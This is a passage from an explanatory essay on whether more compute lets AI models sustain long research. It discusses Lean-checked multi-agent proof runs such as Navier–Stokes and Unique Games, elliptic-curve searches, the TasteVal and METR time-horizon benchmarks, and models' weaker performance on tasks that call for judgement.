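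The difficulty is recognising the useful pairs. Suppose 20 of the 780,000 pairs matter, and the critic approves all of them but also 1% of the rest. It would approve about 7,800 worthless pairs, or 390 for each good one. With a million concepts and one valuable pair in a million, the same error rate would yield about 5 billion worthless ideas and 500,000 good ones. Using more compute to generate ideas would not improve the ratio of good ideas to worthless ones. Letting the critic think longer might, unless it keeps making the same mistakes.

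The alternative is to check only the more promising pairs. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson compared two groups of medical papers that had developed separately. One linked fish oil to less viscous blood, and the other linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to more viscous blood. He proposed treating Raynaud's with fish oil, and later helped build software that searched the literature for other topics with a shared intermediate term. If each of a million concepts shared such a term with a thousand others, only 500 million pairs would remain, and checking them would cost about $190,000.

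Branwen worries that a filter like this would remove the most valuable connections, which may link ideas that seem unrelated. He guesses that daydreaming could use up to 20 times as much compute as a model's ordinary work, but he doesn't measure how often it would find a useful connection. Others expect models to learn to pose useful questions on their own, because training on very hard problems rewards finding smaller problems to solve first. Critics reply that rewarding an ability doesn't guarantee that training can produce it.

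A firm could test the idea on old records for a few hundred dollars. For each connection its staff had made, the firm would give the system only the notes that existed beforehand. It would then count how many of those connections the system found and how many false ones the system produced.

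## What very large budgets have achieved with existing models

A search for connections in the buyer's notes would produce mostly worthless ideas, so it would need a reliable way to reject them. Mathematicians can do this for proofs with Lean, a programming language for writing them. A small program called Lean's kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and earlier steps. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies spent very large budgets on open mathematical problems and used Lean to check the results. These runs come closest to the compute test at full scale, though the companies changed other things besides the budget.

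### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents running an internal OpenAI model proved in 88 hours that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the run went:

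1. Staff gave groups of agents different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite.
2. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group.
3. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction. They proved that this idealised fluid can break down even with no outside force.
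4. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler result in their prompts.
5. Staff used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed them to other groups. The group that found the proof had received such a prompt.
6. After the agents had finished, GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and checking it.

The 10,000 agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, an average of 13 million each. That is slightly more than the 12.5 million in the factory buyer's six-month record of text and thoughts, and about 13 times the context window of a leading public model. If the internal model's window is of similar size, an average agent couldn't have kept all of its own work in context. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, an average of about 270 each, or three an hour, so each agent shared only a small part of what it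 had worked out.

OpenAI doesn't say what notes the agents kept, but they passed information to each other as text, in messages, summaries and prompts. This is good evidence that a system can sustain a project as long, measured in tokens, as the buyer's six months without training on its own findings. The weights changed once, when OpenAI switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model, but OpenAI doesn't say that this training used anything from the run.

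People also made some of the connections between pieces of work. Staff recognised that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes the most promising problem and decided which agents should receive it. In the buyer's example, the equivalent is a manager who notices that last month's work would help with this month's and hands over the file.

The programmer Simon Willison estimates that OpenAI's work on all the problems, which took 300 billion tokens, would cost $15 million at the public output price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes part would cost $6.5 million, or $650 per agent. These estimates exclude the cost of input tokens, and the internal model may be more expensive to run. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, a firm could afford that much written reasoning for one job.

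### The dispute over credit

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems. Buckmaster had spent months on his proof, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. OpenAI began its run on September 1 after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It later connected the rumour to the two men.

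Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a direction it learned about from their work. He also raised the possibility that private material he had entered into Codex had played a role. He alleges that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wanted to leave Alpöge off the author list because Alpöge works for a competitor.

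OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. It acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force. In its announcement, OpenAI said that de-identified data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

The dispute affects how much of the result can be credited to compute, because choosing a direction is part of research. Even by OpenAI's account, the company started with a rumour that the problem could be solved. Knowing that a proof exists makes searching for one much easier to justify, and perhaps easier to carry out.

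### Three days on a quantum conjecture

In November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. PSI's research system ran copies of an Anthropic model that isn't public. Swayne (2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the system had a complete proof on the third day.

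The conjecture concerns how many bits of its input a computer has to read. For a yes-or-no question, a quantum computer's chance of answering yes can be written as a polynomial $f$ in the input bits, with values between 0 and 1. The influence of bit $i$ is the average squared change in $f$ when that bit flips:

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(f(x) - f(x^{(i)}))^2\big]$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is the input $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) uses the example

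$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$$

Flipping bit 4 always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping bit 3 changes it by 0.1, so its influence is only 0.01. According to the conjecture, if $f$ has degree $d$ and variance $v$, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of $v/d$, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer could therefore read an influential bit, look for the next one, and continue until the remaining bits hardly matter. It would then be able to predict the quantum computer's answer on most random inputs without reading exponentially more bits.

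PSI doesn't explain how its system stored or shared intermediate results, but it does report that Lean accepted the first complete proof. PSI then set the system to work on related problems. While working on them, the system improved the original result twice, and Lean accepted the final version. The system seems able to correct and build on earlier work, at least over a few days. But without a run that started the related problems from scratch, nobody can tell how much the first proof helped.

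The harness makes it hard to attribute this result to one cause. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, writes that he doesn't know how much PSI's software contributed compared with the model (Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). He had assumed that OpenAI had tried the conjecture, so he was surprised not to find it among the hundreds of results the company released in October.

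### New ideas or new combinations

Cao thinks a language model alone can't produce truly new ideas, and others make the stronger claim that models only recombine what they have read. The best test of these claims so far is OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, because an expert who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009 has studied the proof in detail.

The conjecture concerns systems of equations of the form

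$$x_i - x_j = b_{ij} \pmod p$$

The conjecture says that when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy even 1% of them is NP-hard, so researchers expect that no efficient method exists. Researchers typically prove such statements with an error-correcting code, a redundant way of writing an answer that lets a few spot checks expose a wrong one. The limits of two known codes, the long code and the Hadamard code, had blocked earlier attempts.

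On the day of the release, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She also complained that the paper was almost impossible to read without AI help and that many citations were irrelevant. Aaronson (2026), who is married to her, published her messages in *The Mathocalypse*.

Moshkovitz then spent weeks on the proof with Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture, and other experts, and her description became more specific. In a talk summary included in Aaronson (2026), *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, she calls the innovation a new code construction, "Hadamard with a noise test". So the proof uses a known ingredient, but also a construction that specialists had not found in years of looking. If that counts as recombination, so does much of the best human mathematics, and the term no longer distinguishes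 what models do from what people do.

The quantum proof also draws on and extends several lines of earlier work, according to the Stanford researchers who studied it. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years. Human researchers were also making progress on Unique Games. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish their own milestone as rumours of the AI proof spread.

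OpenAI's result on multiplying matrices (square tables of numbers) may be an example further from existing methods. The time needed to multiply two matrices with $n$ rows grows roughly as $n^\omega$, and researchers had wanted to know $\omega$ since the late 1960s. In October, OpenAI found a method that lowered the exponent to $9/4$, and in November it proved that no method can do better. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected proving any lower limit above 2 to be much easier than solving P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

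People had posed all of these problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved with Anthropic's models in November. Hassabis doubted whether a model could propose a conjecture that deep, and proving an existing one doesn't show that it could.

The results weaken one of Byrnes's supporting points, his impression that mathematicians agree models haven't produced useful new concepts. His main argument is about learning a new field from context, and Moshkovitz's experience is more informative about that than the proof is. She asked GPT-6 Astra about a central part of the new code, and it answered by combining claims from all over the paper. Astra's knowledge cutoff is in April, months before the paper existed, so it could use a new construction that it had only read about. But one construction in an established field is much less to learn than linear algebra from the beginning.

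### Ten billion billion curves

Compute has helped less in the search for elliptic curves of high rank. These curves have equations of the form $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, and the rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the solutions in which $x$ and $y$ are fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, gives the history of the record:

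| Year | Highest known rank (at least) |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 28 |
| 2024 | 29 |
| August 2026 | 31 |
| November 2026 | 32 |

The 2026 records came from searches that relied heavily on AI. Samuel Li, an engineer who took part, estimates that he and others have searched about $10^{19}$ curves. They found thousands with a rank of at least 30, but only three with a rank of at least 32.

All the new records use a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies introduced in 2006, which involves slicing a particular surface in the right way. Li has since found several other surfaces that work. But nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the three record curves, thinks answering that question will take "some kind of genuine new idea", and his collaborator Lewis Combes sees no sign that any person or computer has such an idea.

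More searching with the same method brought diminishing returns here. This doesn't show that models can't find the missing idea, because the searches were for curves and not for a theory of ranks. The slowdown may also come from the mathematics, since even a better searcher would improve little on the results if very few curves of rank 33 exist, or none.

### Getting more from a fixed budget

Researchers could separate the effect of budget from that of the model by running one model on the same problem with, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents. OpenAI's account includes no such comparison. The Navier–Stokes run used up to 176 times as many agent-hours as the Euler run, but it was on a different problem, started with the Euler result and switched to a newer version of the model.

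Comparisons over time have the same weakness. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes how he tried GPT-5.5 on a problem he had left open in 2016 and it made little progress. About a month later OpenAI had a proof, but from a different model and probably with a different budget.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests models on eight AI research tasks under a fixed budget. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each attempt has 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip and at most 120 hours in total. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt on each task served as the standard.

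They measure how much less computing the model needs than the expert:

$$m = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

Here $C(s)$ is the computing time needed to reach score $s$, and $s$ is the final score of the expert or the model, whichever did worse. If the expert needs all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, then $m = 2$. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average $m$ of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It therefore needed about 17 hours of computing to match what the expert did in 40. Each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

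The value of $m$ for the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But their final scores relative to the expert, regardless of how quickly they reached them, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Newer models reach good results much sooner, but their final results have improved more slowly. Experience had a similar effect on the agents in Continual AutoResearch.

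TasteVal reverses the compute test by fixing the budget for experiments and changing the model. The large improvement shows that a better model can replace experimental computing, but TasteVal can't show whether the improvement came from more training compute, better training or a new design. The budget doesn't count the model's own tokens, so a model can use any number of them within the 120 hours.

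Jaffe and Sherburn point out that sequential and parallel computing aren't interchangeable, because a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while more chips allow more experiments in each round. OpenAI used a great deal of both, running 10,000 agents that could each write millions of tokens in sequence. Sequential computing matters more for the factory buyer, because each month's work depends on what happened the month before.

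### Tasks as long as a work week

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates time horizons for longer work, using the same 50% standard that Ward and colleagues applied to unwritten reasoning. A common way to write this is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $b$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the model has a 50% chance.

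A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The horizon for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR added longer tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

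If this continued, models would go from 40 hours to the buyer's 1,000 in about 17 months, or by the spring of 2028. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a plausible error in METR's measurements of how long tasks take humans could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which would move the date by about four months in either direction.

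Equal multiples of time also don't always mean equal increases in difficulty. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for models hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours. The usual assumption of equal increases fits fairly well for longer tasks, so the discrepancy matters more for the early part of the trend than for recent models.

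A longer horizon doesn't necessarily mean a larger gain, because the model starts each task afresh. The score measures how much it can do in one stretch of work, including whatever it learns along the way. A model with a 1,000-hour horizon could finish a six-month project and begin the next with no memory of it. The trend also covers models that differ in training, size, design and harness, so it can't show which of these lengthened the horizon.

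### Where no program can check the answer

A reliable check makes it worthwhile to buy many attempts. Suppose that one attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a correct proof, and that attempts are independent. With $n$ attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n$$

This is about 1% for 100 attempts and 63% for 10,000. Lean identifies the correct proof among the failures, but the critic in the daydreaming example, with its 1% error rate, would also accept about 100 incorrect ones.

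Checked results are also safe to build on, whereas the buyer's notes have no guarantee of being correct. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the proof at 17.4 million lines of Lean. At ten tokens a line, that would fill a million-token context window about 174 times. An agent doesn't need to read it all, because once Lean has accepted a theorem, later work can use its statement without the proof.

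Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among people. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models could design better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

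These three tests show that success in mathematics is a poor predictor of success in other work. Training may explain part of the difference between fields, because reinforcement learning has an advantage in mathematics, where a program can grade each practice attempt. None of the tests varied the budget, so they don't show that more compute would fail.

A program could check some outcomes of the buyer's work, such as whether the valves arrived on time, but often only after months. OpenAI's agents could test an idea about fluids as fast as their computers ran, whereas 10,000 agents at the factory would have to wait as long for these outcomes as a single agent would.
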